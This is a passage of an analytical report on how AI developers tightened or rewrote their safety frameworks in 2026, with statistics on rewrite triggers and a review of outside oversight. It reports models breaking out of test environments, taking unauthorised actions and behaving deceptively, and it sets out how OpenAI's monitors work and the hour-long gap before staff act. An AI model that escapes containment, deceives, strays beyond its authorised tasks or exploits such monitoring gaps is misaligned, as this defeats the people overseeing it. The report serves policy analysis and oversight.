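OpenAI immediately stopped its advanced models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It then examined each type of work separately before letting it resume. Over the following weeks, it required stronger isolation for any work that ran code written by a model and began removing shared services that an intruder could use to move between systems.

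After finding on 7 August that Astra might be Critical, OpenAI said it would work with government agencies and some AI safety organisations to test the model. By 18 August, a significant amount of Astra work was still on hold because it did not yet meet the new security requirements. Safety research had priority for moving to the more secure systems.

OpenAI also described its new monitoring in unusual detail. Small detectors check the model's internal activity at every token, the small unit of text that a model produces at each step. Anything suspicious goes to more powerful automated investigators, which check the model's actions and written reasoning for signs of data theft, unauthorised access or attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI aims for the system to issue an alert within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, it expects staff to stop the activity if they can't establish within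 another 30 minutes that the alarm was false. A model could therefore continue for up to an hour after the first sign of trouble, which is a long time because models work much faster than people.

OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used for monitored inference, meaning the running of a model as opposed to updating it. Constantin called this "a fifth of the machine", which overstates it because the estimate doesn't cover the rest of a company's computing. If monitored inference made up half of that computing, the monitoring would add 10% to the total. That is still a lot of computing to use on a safeguard that no published commitment requires.

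OpenAI later linked the two-week pause in reinforcement learning to the Hugging Face incident, and said in *Path to Astra* that it paused training to harden the training systems. The finding about Astra led to additional steps, such as monitoring every use of the model with tools. The incident therefore seems to account for most of the early pause, and the if-then commitment for less of it than the announcement of 7 August suggested.

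OpenAI restarted its largest reinforcement learning run on 28 August but continued to hold back some smaller experiments. Four days later it announced that Astra was Critical. In tests by experts, Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and combined them into working attacks. To check whether Astra had also become safer, OpenAI recreated the conditions of the Hugging Face incident with very hard tasks and tempting targets nearby. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, tried to reach those targets in 56% of the tests when it ran without production safeguards, while Astra never tried to reach them.

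This is encouraging, but OpenAI wrote the test after the incident and knew what behavior it wanted to remove, so Astra might behave differently in a situation nobody had thought to test. Another reason for caution is that in late September OpenAI shelved Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the head of safety, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developer intends. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) relayed that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do.

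The shelving is better evidence of stricter practice than the August pause, because OpenAI gave up a planned product even though there had been no public disaster. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November and said that month that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

### The framework OpenAI has not yet rewritten

The text has changed much more slowly. On 18 August OpenAI promised to "evolve" the Preparedness Framework to cover safeguards in training as well as in deployment. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on 28 September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run. It offered initial guidelines and said OpenAI was "working on a framework to codify these practices". By early December, more than three months after the August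 promise, OpenAI had not published the new version of the Preparedness Framework.

So far, the incident has led OpenAI to announce a rewrite but not to complete it. The delay may be sensible, because OpenAI expects its guidelines to change as it learns more, and a company that commits to rules too early may find them unworkable later, as Anthropic did with its higher safety levels. But OpenAI has released two Astra models while its framework has no developed standard for a Critical model. It can change the rules it currently uses without showing anyone an earlier version.

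OpenAI was also reorganising its safety staff that summer, which may have slowed the drafting, and there was a dispute over whether it had disbanded its Preparedness team. When the new framework comes out, it will be worth checking whether it still includes the monitoring, and whether OpenAI says it "will" or "may" do it.

### Anthropic's first pause

Anthropic also reported two incidents in late July, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions. It then paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks, according to Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026). It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and product teams stopped developing new features. Each reassigned team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its usual work, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training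 after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

Anthropic disclosed this pause only at the start of September, about two weeks after OpenAI disclosed its own. In August, OpenAI had seemed to be the only one of the two that had stopped any training. The delay shows how long a developer can go without disclosing a major change in practice. Anthropic's policy stayed the same throughout.

Two companies tightened their practices within weeks of each other, which suggests a shared cause, namely that models had become able to break out of test environments. Imitation may explain part of the disclosure, but it probably doesn't explain the pauses, because each company was reacting to its own incidents.

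### Anthropic's slowdown of November 2026

On 30 November Anthropic slowed down again, this time without an incident. It postponed its next model's pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) from November until at least January and paused general releases of new frontier models, as Eadicicco reported. It also promised not to use any model that advances the frontier for research on making AI more capable during the 14 days after training that model.

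Amodei wrote that Anthropic wanted better alignment and stronger protection for its model weights. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that the delay was "not due to any safety or security incidents", or to a credible concern that one had happened. Outsiders can't verify this, but Anthropic had disclosed its July incidents, so it had less reason to hide another.

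Earlier incidents may have had an influence even though there was no new one. In September, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that he had become convinced "over the last few months" that AI progress had to slow down. Those months included Anthropic's incidents and the break-in at Hugging Face, but the first reason he gave was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer. An incident may change what executives believe and so contribute to a decision they make months later for a seemingly unrelated reason.

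There are other possible causes. Nolan noted that Anthropic was facing mounting criticism from the AI safety community, once its closest ally. Amodei also presented the steps as a first attempt to follow principles that he wants Congress to turn into law, including a waiting period of 60 to 90 days for all frontier developers. A company may tighten its practice partly to influence a law that it expects anyway. The share sale is a less likely cause than it appears from the dates. The training run was due to start in November, so Anthropic may have already decided to delay it when its shares began trading on the 19th.

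### How much time the slowdown buys

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, used its model of AI development to estimate that the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The estimate is so small because Anthropic is still doing its other research, and much of that work will be ready to use when the training run begins. Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low.

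The 14-day wait could matter more, because Anthropic would repeat it with each new model. If the wait stayed in force while AI increasingly automated AI research, Lifland estimates that it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same forecasting model and estimates that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The effect is limited because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Since both estimates rely on the same forecasting model, their rough agreement is little evidence that it is right.

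Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14 days so inadequate that he is nearly speechless, and he wants developers to stop. But these estimates measure only how much later dangerous models will arrive, and Amodei said the training delay was mainly meant to improve security and alignment before the run. Six weeks could be enough to fix a known weakness in how the company protects its model weights, even if it barely delays the next model's abilities. But it is far too short if, as Lifland thinks, making superintelligent AI safe will take many years.

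### Written commitments and reversible decisions

Most of the tightening in 2026 happened outside the safety frameworks. The table shows where each company put its main measures and what obstacles it would face in undoing them.

| Measure | Where it is written | What limits a reversal |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: safeguards before releasing a Critical model | Preparedness Framework | OpenAI would have to revise the framework or announce that it is using its competitor clause |
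| OpenAI: monitoring of training and tests that involve tools | Blog post, August | No published procedure |
| OpenAI: safety documentation before large training runs | Guidelines, September | No published procedure; OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration |
| OpenAI: shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | Decision about one model | None, though a release would be visible |
| Anthropic: training delay | Amodei's essay | A stated minimum of six weeks |
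| Anthropic: pause on general releases | Amodei's essay | None, though a release would be visible |
| Anthropic: 14-day wait | Amodei's essay, "as an experiment" | Anthropic can end the experiment |

Only the first measure belongs to a safety framework, and it dates from 2025. The 14-day wait is also a commitment, because Anthropic says it "will" wait, and so is OpenAI's monitoring requirement. But the rules for disclosing revisions, such as Anthropic's promise to publish policy changes in advance and California's requirement to justify material changes, don't clearly cover a chief executive's essay or a blog post. Until Anthropic formalises its steps, as Amodei hopes it will, it could drop them without revising its policy.

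A company can still drop a promise written into its framework, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause, but the public can then compare the old text with the new one. Some unwritten decisions are almost as easy to check. For example, people will notice if Anthropic resumes general releases. The 14-day wait and OpenAI's monitoring are harder to check because they happen inside the companies. If OpenAI monitored fewer training runs to recover some of that 20%, or Anthropic started using a new model for research after ten days, the public might learn of it only from an employee, from one of the outside assessors now working inside both companies, or after another incident.

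## Taken together, do these triggers predict a rewrite?

A list of triggers compiled by working backwards from rewrites can't show whether those events give any warning, because it leaves out the periods without a rewrite. Almost any rewrite has a trigger that is easy to find afterwards. In the six months before OpenAI replaced its framework in April 2025, the company signed a large funding deal, announced a restructuring and lost several people who had led its safety work. But similar events also came before many periods in which the framework stayed the same.

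A fairer test divides each developer's history into equal periods and compares how often a given trigger came before periods with a rewrite and before periods without one.

### Rewrites and quiet quarters

The unit in this test is one developer in one calendar quarter. A quarter contains a rewrite if the developer published a version of its framework that, by Zhu's counts, changed more than half of the existing commitments. All other quarters are "quiet", including those with smaller revisions. A trigger counts if it happened in the six months before the quarter began.

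Zhu lists the date of every version. Anthropic's policy page and OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) confirm the dates of three of the six rewrites.

| Developer | First framework | Quarters counted | Rewrites | Quiet quarters | Source for the dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19 Sep 2023 | 12 | 15 Oct 2024; 24 Feb 2026 | 10 | Zhu; Anthropic |
| OpenAI | 18 Dec 2023 | 11 | 15 Apr 2025 | 10 | Zhu; OpenAI |
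| Google DeepMind | 17 May 2024 | 8 | 22 Sep 2025 | 7 | Zhu |
| xAI | 10 Feb 2025 | 6 | 20 Aug 2025; 30 Jun 2026 | 4 | Zhu |

The table depends on several coding choices:

- Counting starts in the first full quarter after a developer's first framework and ends in September 2026, when Zhu finished collecting documents.
- Google DeepMind published version 2.0 in February 2025, but Zhu did not trace its changes, so the test leaves that quarter out.
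- Anthropic's untraced revisions count as small. This relies partly on Anthropic's own description of version 2.1 as "minor", although that version added one capability threshold and split another in two.
- New commitments do not count as alterations. Google DeepMind's version 3.1 therefore stays at 41% and its quarter is quiet.
- Only new versions of the safety framework count. The test ignores changes to a company's legal structure and separate documents, such as the OpenAI framework of May 2026 on its legal duties.
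- A trigger in the same quarter as a rewrite does not count, even if it came first, because nobody could have used it to make a forecast when the quarter began.

The four developers made six rewrites in 37 quarters, a base rate of 16%. Someone who knew nothing about recent events could use that figure as a forecast for any quarter. It is imprecise, with a 95% interval of 8% to 31% by the method Zhu uses. If Google DeepMind's versions 2.0 and 3.1 both counted as rewrites, the base rate would be 21%.

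### What a likelihood ratio measures

A likelihood ratio shows how much a trigger should change that forecast:

likelihood ratio = share of rewrites that the trigger preceded ÷ share of quiet quarters that it preceded

The odds of a rewrite start at 6 to 31. Multiplying them by the ratio gives the odds after the trigger occurs. A ratio of 3, for example, raises the odds to 18 to 31 and the chance of a rewrite from 16% to 37%. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio below 1 lowers them.

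Competitors' releases have a ratio very close to 1. OpenAI alone released ChatGPT Agent in July 2025, GPT-5 in August and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). For Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, at least one of these releases came in the six months before each of the three quarters from October 2025 to June 2026. Across the three companies, the trigger therefore preceded all nine quarters, two with rewrites and seven quiet, so the ratio for these quarters is 100% ÷ 100%, or exactly 1.

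If every rival's releases are counted over the whole period, about 99% of six-month windows would contain one. If a release preceded all six rewrites and 30 of the 31 quiet quarters, the likelihood ratio would be 1.03, and knowing of a release would raise the chance of a rewrite from 16.2% to 16.7%.

This would be true even if competition had caused all six rewrites, because there is no quarter without competition to compare with the others. The ratio measures how useful an event is as a warning, which can be very different from its importance as a cause. To study competition as a cause, researchers would need a measure of it that varies, such as whether a rival had just overtaken the developer's best model.

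### Leadership and funding

Leadership events can be almost as common as releases if they are defined broadly. A broad count for OpenAI includes the board crisis of November 2023 and the departures and reshuffles of safety leaders listed in published timelines. By that count, OpenAI had a leadership event before its one rewrite and before nine of its ten quiet quarters (all but the last quarter of 2025). The ratio of the two rates is therefore 1.1.

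A narrower definition includes only changes in who is in charge of the framework. OpenAI had two, when Aleksander Mądry and then Joaquin Quiñonero Candela left as head of Preparedness. Anthropic had one in October 2024, when it put a new person in charge of enforcing its policy, according to *Anthropic Updates Its Responsible Scaling Policy With New Danger Thresholds*. Holden Karnofsky's arrival does not count, because he did not take over that job and joined well before the six-month window.

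The funding test uses only the four quarters from April 2025 to March 2026, for which lists of funding deals cover both companies. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet and does not raise its own funding rounds. A complete test would also need xAI's funding and leadership changes, dated the same way.

| Event | Date | Source for the date | Quarters it preceded |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moves Mądry to other research | July 2024 | Obsolete | Q4 2024, Q1 2025 |
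| Anthropic announces a new person in charge of enforcement | 15 Oct 2024 | Anthropic | Q1 and Q2 2025 |
| OpenAI raises $6.6 billion | Late 2024 | Ebrahim | Q1 2025, Q2 2025 (rewrite) |
| Candela leaves the Preparedness post | Late March 2025 | Obsolete | Q2 2025 (rewrite), Q3 2025 |
| SoftBank agrees to invest in OpenAI | 31 March 2025 | SoftBank | Q2 2025 (rewrite), Q3 2025 |
| Anthropic's large deals | March, Sept and Nov 2025; Feb 2026 | AllMind | Every quarter from Q2 2025 to Q3 2026, including Q1 2026 (rewrite) |

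The next table gives the results, along with three comparisons that do not involve leaders or money. The last column shows the results after one reasonable change to the coding.

| Predictor | Developers | Rewrites it preceded | Quiet quarters it preceded | Ratio | Ratio after one change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's releases | Its three rivals | 2 of 2 | 7 of 7 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Any change among safety leaders or the board | OpenAI | 1 of 1 | 9 of 10 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
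| New person in charge of the framework | OpenAI, Anthropic | 1 of 3 | 5 of 20 | 1.3 | 0 to 3.3 |
| Large funding deal | OpenAI, Anthropic | 2 of 2 | 4 of 6 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| California's law takes effect | All four | 1 of 6 | 7 of 31 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| No new version for six months | All four | 3 of 6 | 9 of 31 | 1.7 | 2.1 |

The result for a new person in charge of the framework depends almost entirely on one case, Candela's departure. If he moved because the new framework was nearly done, his departure was a result of the rewrite and should not count as a trigger. No rewrite then has this trigger, and the ratio falls from 1.3 to 0. The ratio would also be 0 if he had moved about a week later, in April, because his departure would then have fallen in the same quarter as the rewrite.

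The Anthropic case could shift the result in the opposite direction. The company announced its new enforcer together with version 2.0, so the appointment came too late to count as a trigger. If that person had already taken over in September, the trigger would have preceded two of the three rewrites and only four of the 20 quiet quarters, and the ratio would be 3.3.

It is also unclear whether a vacancy counts as a leadership event. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported in late December 2025 that OpenAI was looking for a head of preparedness. Counting that search adds two quiet quarters and lowers the ratio to just under 1. These readings of the same few events are all defensible, but they range from treating leadership changes as a useful warning to treating them as no warning at all.

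The funding result is less sensitive, but it is weak. The ratio is 1.5 if SoftBank's investment in OpenAI is dated to the day it signed the agreement. If the investment is dated to the two payments, in April and December 2025, every quarter in the test has a funding event before it and the ratio falls to 1. Both rewrites already have a funding event before them, so finding more deals could only lower the ratio.

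### Two predictors with firmer dates

California's law on advanced AI took effect on 1 January 2026, an undisputed date, and affected all four developers at once. Over the next two quarters there was only one rewrite, at xAI, and the other seven developer-quarters had none. On this count, rewrites were slightly less likely after the law took effect, with a ratio of 0.7. If Google DeepMind's version 3.1 counted as a rewrite because of its added commitments, the ratio would double to 1.4. The law is also only one event, even though it covers four developers. Some companies probably prepared before it took effect, as xAI did with its small revision on 30 December.

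The best-performing predictor in the table is a gap of at least six months since a developer last published a version of its framework. It requires no news, and developers were somewhat more likely to rewrite their frameworks in the quarter after such a gap, with a ratio of 1.7. This fits the idea that companies save up changes, but the evidence is weak. If the rewrites had fallen in random quarters, at least three of the six would have followed such a gap 29% of the time. The predictor would also have given false alarms for OpenAI, where six of the ten quarters without a rewrite came after one.

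Treating "the developer is xAI" as a predictor of rewrites gives a ratio of 2.6, higher than any ratio in the table before recoding. xAI rewrote its framework in two of six quarters, and OpenAI in one of 11. When a test combines developers, a difference between companies can therefore look like the effect of a trigger. If xAI also changed its leaders more often than the others, for example, leadership changes would seem to predict rewrites even if they didn't cause them at any company.

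### Triggers that arrive together

The ratios also can't be multiplied into a combined forecast. That would be valid only if the triggers were independent of one another within both the rewrite quarters and the quiet quarters, and they are not.

At OpenAI, for example, a change in the head of Preparedness and a new funding agreement both preceded the second and third quarters of 2025, and neither preceded the next two quarters. Only the second quarter of 2025 contained a rewrite. Because no quarter had one trigger without the other, it is impossible to tell from these four quarters whether leadership or funding was the better warning. Treating the two triggers as separate evidence would count the same quarters twice.

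The events of summer 2026 are even harder to separate, because the Hugging Face break-in, the departures of several safety leaders and the finding about Astra all came within a few weeks. Researchers might also disagree about whether to record the reported end of the Preparedness team, which OpenAI disputes (Constantin, *OpenAI preparedness team*, 2026).

OpenAI also pointed to rapid progress in its research and, according to Axios, told reporters that its new safeguards were not simply a reaction to the break-in. That progress could have led to both the break-in and the finding about Astra, since a more capable model is better at escaping its test environment and more likely to cross a threshold. In that case, the incident would predict a rewrite partly because it is a sign of that progress.

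To separate such causes, we need quarters in which only one of them is present. Comparing companies can provide some. For instance, if an incident affects one developer while a new law affects them all, the other developers face only the law. But there are only six rewrites, and even two yes-or-no triggers produce four combinations, which leaves an average of 1.5 rewrites for each.

### Too few cases, and too much hindsight

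A high likelihood ratio can be weak evidence when it rests on only two or three rewrites. The most favourable result for leadership changes is a ratio of 3.3. Six of the 23 quarters at OpenAI and Anthropic followed a change in who ran the framework, and two of the three rewrites fell in those six. If the rewrites had fallen at random, at least two would have landed in those six quarters about 16% of the time.

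The chance of being misled grows as researchers try more triggers. If they test five unrelated triggers, each with a 16% chance of producing such a result by luck, the chance that at least one does so is about 57%. The number of attempts is hard to know because researchers also choose between broad and narrow definitions, signing and payment dates, and windows of different lengths, usually after seeing when the rewrites happened. The six-month gap between versions has the same weakness, since Zhu had already published the dates.

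The six rewrites may not be independent either. xAI and Google DeepMind published theirs 33 days apart in 2025, so both may have been responding to the same event. Anthropic's second rewrite also changed a document its first had produced.

Suppose a trigger comes before 25% of quiet quarters. By a rough calculation, if its true ratio is 3, researchers would need about eight rewrites for at least an 80% chance of telling it apart from a useless trigger at the usual 5% significance level. If its true ratio is 2, they would need roughly two dozen. The four developers together have produced about 2.6 rewrites a year, so two dozen would take around nine years at that rate. Adding more developers would help, but most of the others have revised their frameworks only once or not at all.

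### What climate pledges show about method

Research on corporate climate targets has a much larger sample and avoids one of the main errors in lists of triggers, which is to include only companies that people noticed breaking a promise. Lu (2025) starts with every company that had set an emissions target ending in 2020, 1,041 in all, and traces what happened to each target.

Lu found that 88 companies missed their targets, but the media covered only three of those failures. A researcher who collected cases from the news would have missed almost all of them, and the three that were covered might have had unusual causes. AI developers attract more attention, but the same problem applies. A dramatic rewrite gets coverage and an explanation, while few people write about a quarter in which a company signed a deal, lost an executive and left its policy alone.

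The study also shows how to treat missing information. *Accountability of Corporate Emissions Reduction Targets*, from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, reports that 320 of the 1,041 companies had "disappeared", meaning that the researchers could find no information about the outcome of their targets. Of the 721 companies with known outcomes, 12% failed. Across all 1,041, the failure rate could be anywhere from 8%, if every company that disappeared met its target, to 39%, if none did. Counting these companies separately is more honest than assuming they met their targets. The test of AI developers leaves out Google DeepMind's untraced quarter for the same reason.

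These figures do not provide a base rate for AI safety frameworks. A climate target has an end date and usually a number to compare with the result, while a safety framework has no date on which someone must declare it kept or broken. Missing a target is also different from rewriting it. But Lu's data give reason to doubt that outside pressure makes rewrites predictable. Lu found no significant stock market reaction and no significant change in the tone of media coverage after companies missed their targets. If companies face so little reaction when they break a promise, when they break it may depend mostly on internal decisions that outsiders cannot see.

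Researchers could run a better test by fixing the list of triggers and the coding rules before the next rewrites. OpenAI's promised framework would be a poor first case. If the company publishes it by the end of March 2027, the incident and the departures of July 2026 will fall within the six-month window, but OpenAI had already said in August that it would revise the document, so anyone could have predicted a new version without knowing about the triggers. Google DeepMind and xAI would provide a cleaner test, as long as researchers also record the quarters in which a trigger occurs and neither company changes anything.

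## Can outside oversight see a rewrite coming?

Leadership changes, funding deals and rivals' releases have given outsiders little warning of a rewrite. Outsiders can also read what a developer has written about its plans, follow organisations that track policy changes, listen to employees and, since late 2026, hear from researchers working inside OpenAI.

A source's usefulness depends on when its information arrives. To forecast a rewrite, outsiders need evidence about a decision the company has not yet made. To respond to one, for instance by asking the board to reconsider, they need to see the new text before it takes effect. To detect one afterwards, they need only compare the old and new versions.

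### What people predicted

In July 2024, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht wrote that scaling policies "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". They reasoned that the investors and computing suppliers who pay for AI training would not tolerate promises that cut their returns, so even a company founded for safety would end up maximising profit. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, treats Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026 as confirming this prediction.

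Anthropic did drop its promise to pause, nineteen months after the prediction. But it gave competition as its main reason, and there is no sign that investors had asked for the change. OpenAI accepted an expensive pause in August 2026, when its rule on Critical models had become inconvenient. The prediction is also hard to refute, because it has no deadline and people can decide afterwards what counted as inconvenient.

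It is much easier to predict that a company will change its promises than to predict when. Suppose that every quarter carries the 16% base rate of rewrites found for the four main developers. The chance of at least one rewrite at a given developer within two years is then

1 − (31/37)⁸ ≈ 76%

Someone with no special insight could therefore predict a rewrite within two years and be right about three times in four. If they had to name the calendar quarter in advance, they would be right about one time in six.

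Anthropic had also warned from the start that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adhere to similar ones, as Karnofsky points out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. By 2025 other developers clearly had not adopted equally strict policies, so a careful reader had good reason to doubt the promise to pause, but could not tell from the warning when Anthropic would change it.

After a rewrite, people tend to remember having expected it. When Mowshowitz posted about the new policy on LessWrong as thezvi, one commenter objected to people who make predictions in private and boast about them later. The commenter gave more credit to Mikhail Samin, whose article of 29 November 2025 called Anthropic untrustworthy unless its governance changed. Samin's title was a public warning but gave no probability or deadline.

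### Scoring a forecast

Prediction markets leave a better record. On Manifold, where people bet play money, the price of a bet shows how likely traders think an event is. In January 2025, traders in Manifold's *Will Anthropic announce one of their AI systems is ASL-4 or higher* put the chance of an announcement by the end of the year at 6%, and Anthropic did not make one.

The Brier score measures how far a forecast was from the outcome:

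*B* = (*p* − *o*)²

Here *p* is the forecast probability, and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The market's score is (0.06 − 0)² = 0.0036. A perfect forecast scores 0, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. The market's score was excellent, but the question was easy because Anthropic had not yet activated even the level below.

The companion question about that lower level, Manifold's *Will Anthropic announce one of their AI systems is ASL-3*, was harder to score. It stood at 72% in April 2025. The following month Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards because it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. A yes resolution required Anthropic to assert "without hedging" that a model was ASL-3, and by July Manifold traders were disputing whether activating the safeguards as a precaution counted. The forecast scores 0.08 if it did and 0.52 if it did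 not. When a developer has discretion over whether a model has crossed a threshold, outsiders may disagree afterward about whether a forecast was right.

These markets were about thresholds, so even an accurate one could fail to predict a rewrite. In December 2025, traders in Manifold's *When will Anthropic reach or surpass ASL-4* gave Anthropic a 55% chance of reaching that level before the second half of 2029. Someone who expected Anthropic to abandon its promise only on reaching ASL-4 would have thought there were probably years left. Anthropic published the rewrite less than three months later, before reaching ASL-4.

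A useful market would instead let people bet on whether a developer will weaken a named commitment by a given date. Their forecasts would also need a baseline. Over the 37 quarters counted for the four main developers, always forecasting a 16% chance of a rewrite would have earned an average Brier score of 0.136, compared with 0.162 for always forecasting zero. A skilled forecaster would have to score below 0.136, and because rewrites are rare, it would take many quarters to tell skill from luck.

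For now, the best clues to the timing of a rewrite are dates the companies have set themselves. The forecasting company FutureSearch lists several for Anthropic. Anthropic's Roadmap targets 1 January 2027 for comprehensive monitoring and 15 January for a framework on the pace of AI development, and its next Risk Report is due around February. OpenAI has announced that it will revise its Preparedness Framework. Outsiders can use these plans to decide where to look, but a company can miss its own dates, and the plans don't show whether the new commitments will be stronger or weaker.

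### When the law requires notice

California and the European Union require developers to report changes to their safety frameworks. The table compares those rules, as Zhu describes them, with the promise in Anthropic's policy.

| Rule | What the developer provides | Deadline | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The modified framework and a justification | 30 days after a material modification | The public |
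| EU Code of Practice | The update, with a changelog on how and why the framework changed | Five business days | The EU's AI Office |
| Anthropic's policy | The new text and a log of differences | Before it takes effect | The public |

Under both legal regimes, outsiders are informed of a change only after the company has decided to make it. If SB 53 had applied to version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic could have waited until 26 March to publish it. The European deadline is shorter, but the company sends the update to a regulator, which cannot veto it.

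Of the three promises, only Anthropic's involves advance notice, and it sets no minimum period. Anthropic released version 3.0 on the day it took effect, so outsiders had almost no time to respond.

SB 53 may not cover the promises that matter most. According to Gallagher, Anthropic did not submit its Responsible Scaling Policy to meet the law. Just before the law took effect, the company published a separate, much less detailed Frontier Compliance Framework, which defines levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. If Gallagher is right, Anthropic has to justify changes to the compliance document but can rewrite the Responsible Scaling Policy without any legal notice.

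New York's RAISE Act also requires developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework and follow it, as Gallagher notes. This requirement does not in itself provide advance notice that a framework will change. It may even encourage a rewrite, since a company that expects to miss a commitment can avoid the penalty by amending it first. That incentive is weak in California, where the maximum fine of $1 million per violation is trivial for companies worth hundreds of billions.

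There is no sign yet that California's law has made companies explain their changes better. Zhu compared revisions published before and after the law took effect on 1 January 2026. By the strict measure, the companies' explanations failed to identify 60% of material changes in the three earlier revisions and 67% in the five later ones. Eight revisions are too few to show that the law had no effect, and some came from companies outside the United States. But a company can comply by explaining in general terms why it changed its framework, without listing what it changed.

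The AI Office could publish its own list of weakened commitments soon after each revision. Zhu points out that the Office already has the documents it needs to compare versions for every company that signed the Code. The list would help outsiders detect changes even where the company's changelog was vague.

### What trackers can notice early

The Midas Project, a nonprofit, runs a public tracker called Watchtower, which logs changes to AI companies' safety policies, including unannounced ones. A tracker like this mostly detects rewrites after they are published. But the Midas Project also looks for cases where a company seems to break its policy or interpret it loosely, which could be early signs that a commitment is at risk.

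xAI is the clearest case. Its framework of August 2025 barred the release of a model that gave dishonest answers more than half the time on the MASK test. About a week later, according to Gallagher, xAI released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, that scored 71.9%. xAI argued that the limit did not apply because the model was meant for coding. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%, just inside the limit. In June 2026, xAI removed the limit. Anyone who had followed the dispute had about ten months' warning that this commitment was fragile.

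OpenAI had a similar dispute in February 2026 over GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it classified as High in cybersecurity. Critics, including the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler, argued that the Preparedness Framework required safeguards against misalignment for such a model. OpenAI called the wording ambiguous and said these safeguards were meant only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods, an ability it had no robust way to test. Six months later it announced it would revise the framework, though for other reasons. When the new version comes out, outsiders can check whether OpenAI changed the disputed passage.

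Google was an exception to this pattern. In the same month, it released an updated "Deep Think" mode for Gemini 3 that scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, against 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework required new evaluations after a material increase in performance. Google first told the Midas Project that the older model's evaluations applied, then added that it had done further tests. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro, which suggested to Gallagher that Deep Think had already been running on a new model. Yet when Google DeepMind revised its framework that April, it strengthened more commitments than it weakened.

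Three disputes are too few to show how often a strained interpretation leads to a rewrite. The Midas Project looks for violations and is critical of the companies, so its list may leave out borderline cases that nobody found troubling. Disputes over interpretation are still a promising signal to study because each concerns a specific commitment. A dispute over the MASK limit identifies the sentence that may change next, while a change of chief executive might precede any kind of revision.

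### What employees know

Employees learn about a rewrite first. Version 3.0 took a year to prepare, so many people at Anthropic must have known about it months before the public did. Outsiders who could talk to them would have had time to respond.

Employees' warnings often reach the public late. On 29 September 2026, about two months after the break-in at Hugging Face, the New York Times reported that OpenAI staff had raised concerns about the cybersecurity of its models months before the incident. Duball writes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the report drew on company emails in which executives called for faster testing, and that the testing then went ahead without adequate security checks.

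Whistleblower channels are also poorly suited to exposing planned rewrites. They are usually meant for reporting danger or lawbreaking, and a company that loosens a voluntary policy may be doing nothing illegal. An employee who shared a draft with outsiders would probably breach confidentiality without the protection someone reporting a crime might get. These channels are better at exposing drift, such as when staff skip tests that the published framework still requires.

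### Outside researchers at OpenAI

On 12 September 2026, Altman pledged that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to OpenAI's systems, after Anthropic promised a similar programme. Later that month, OpenAI published principles that ask outside assessors to allow time to fix problems before publishing their findings (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). In November, OpenAI named four organisations for a pilot.

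The next table draws on Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and the passages of OpenAI's announcement quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

| Assessor | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert the methods used to align or control them, and whether OpenAI could detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
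| METR | Misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and later its monitoring | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and similar behavior | Six weeks from early December; one public report |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models, to help debug training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

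The assessors have real access. Transluce, for instance, can read the raw reasoning of at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, along with transcripts from training and unpublished tests. It accepts no payment from OpenAI beyond computing costs and equipment. But OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant its requests for more access. Transluce plans to publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, and says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

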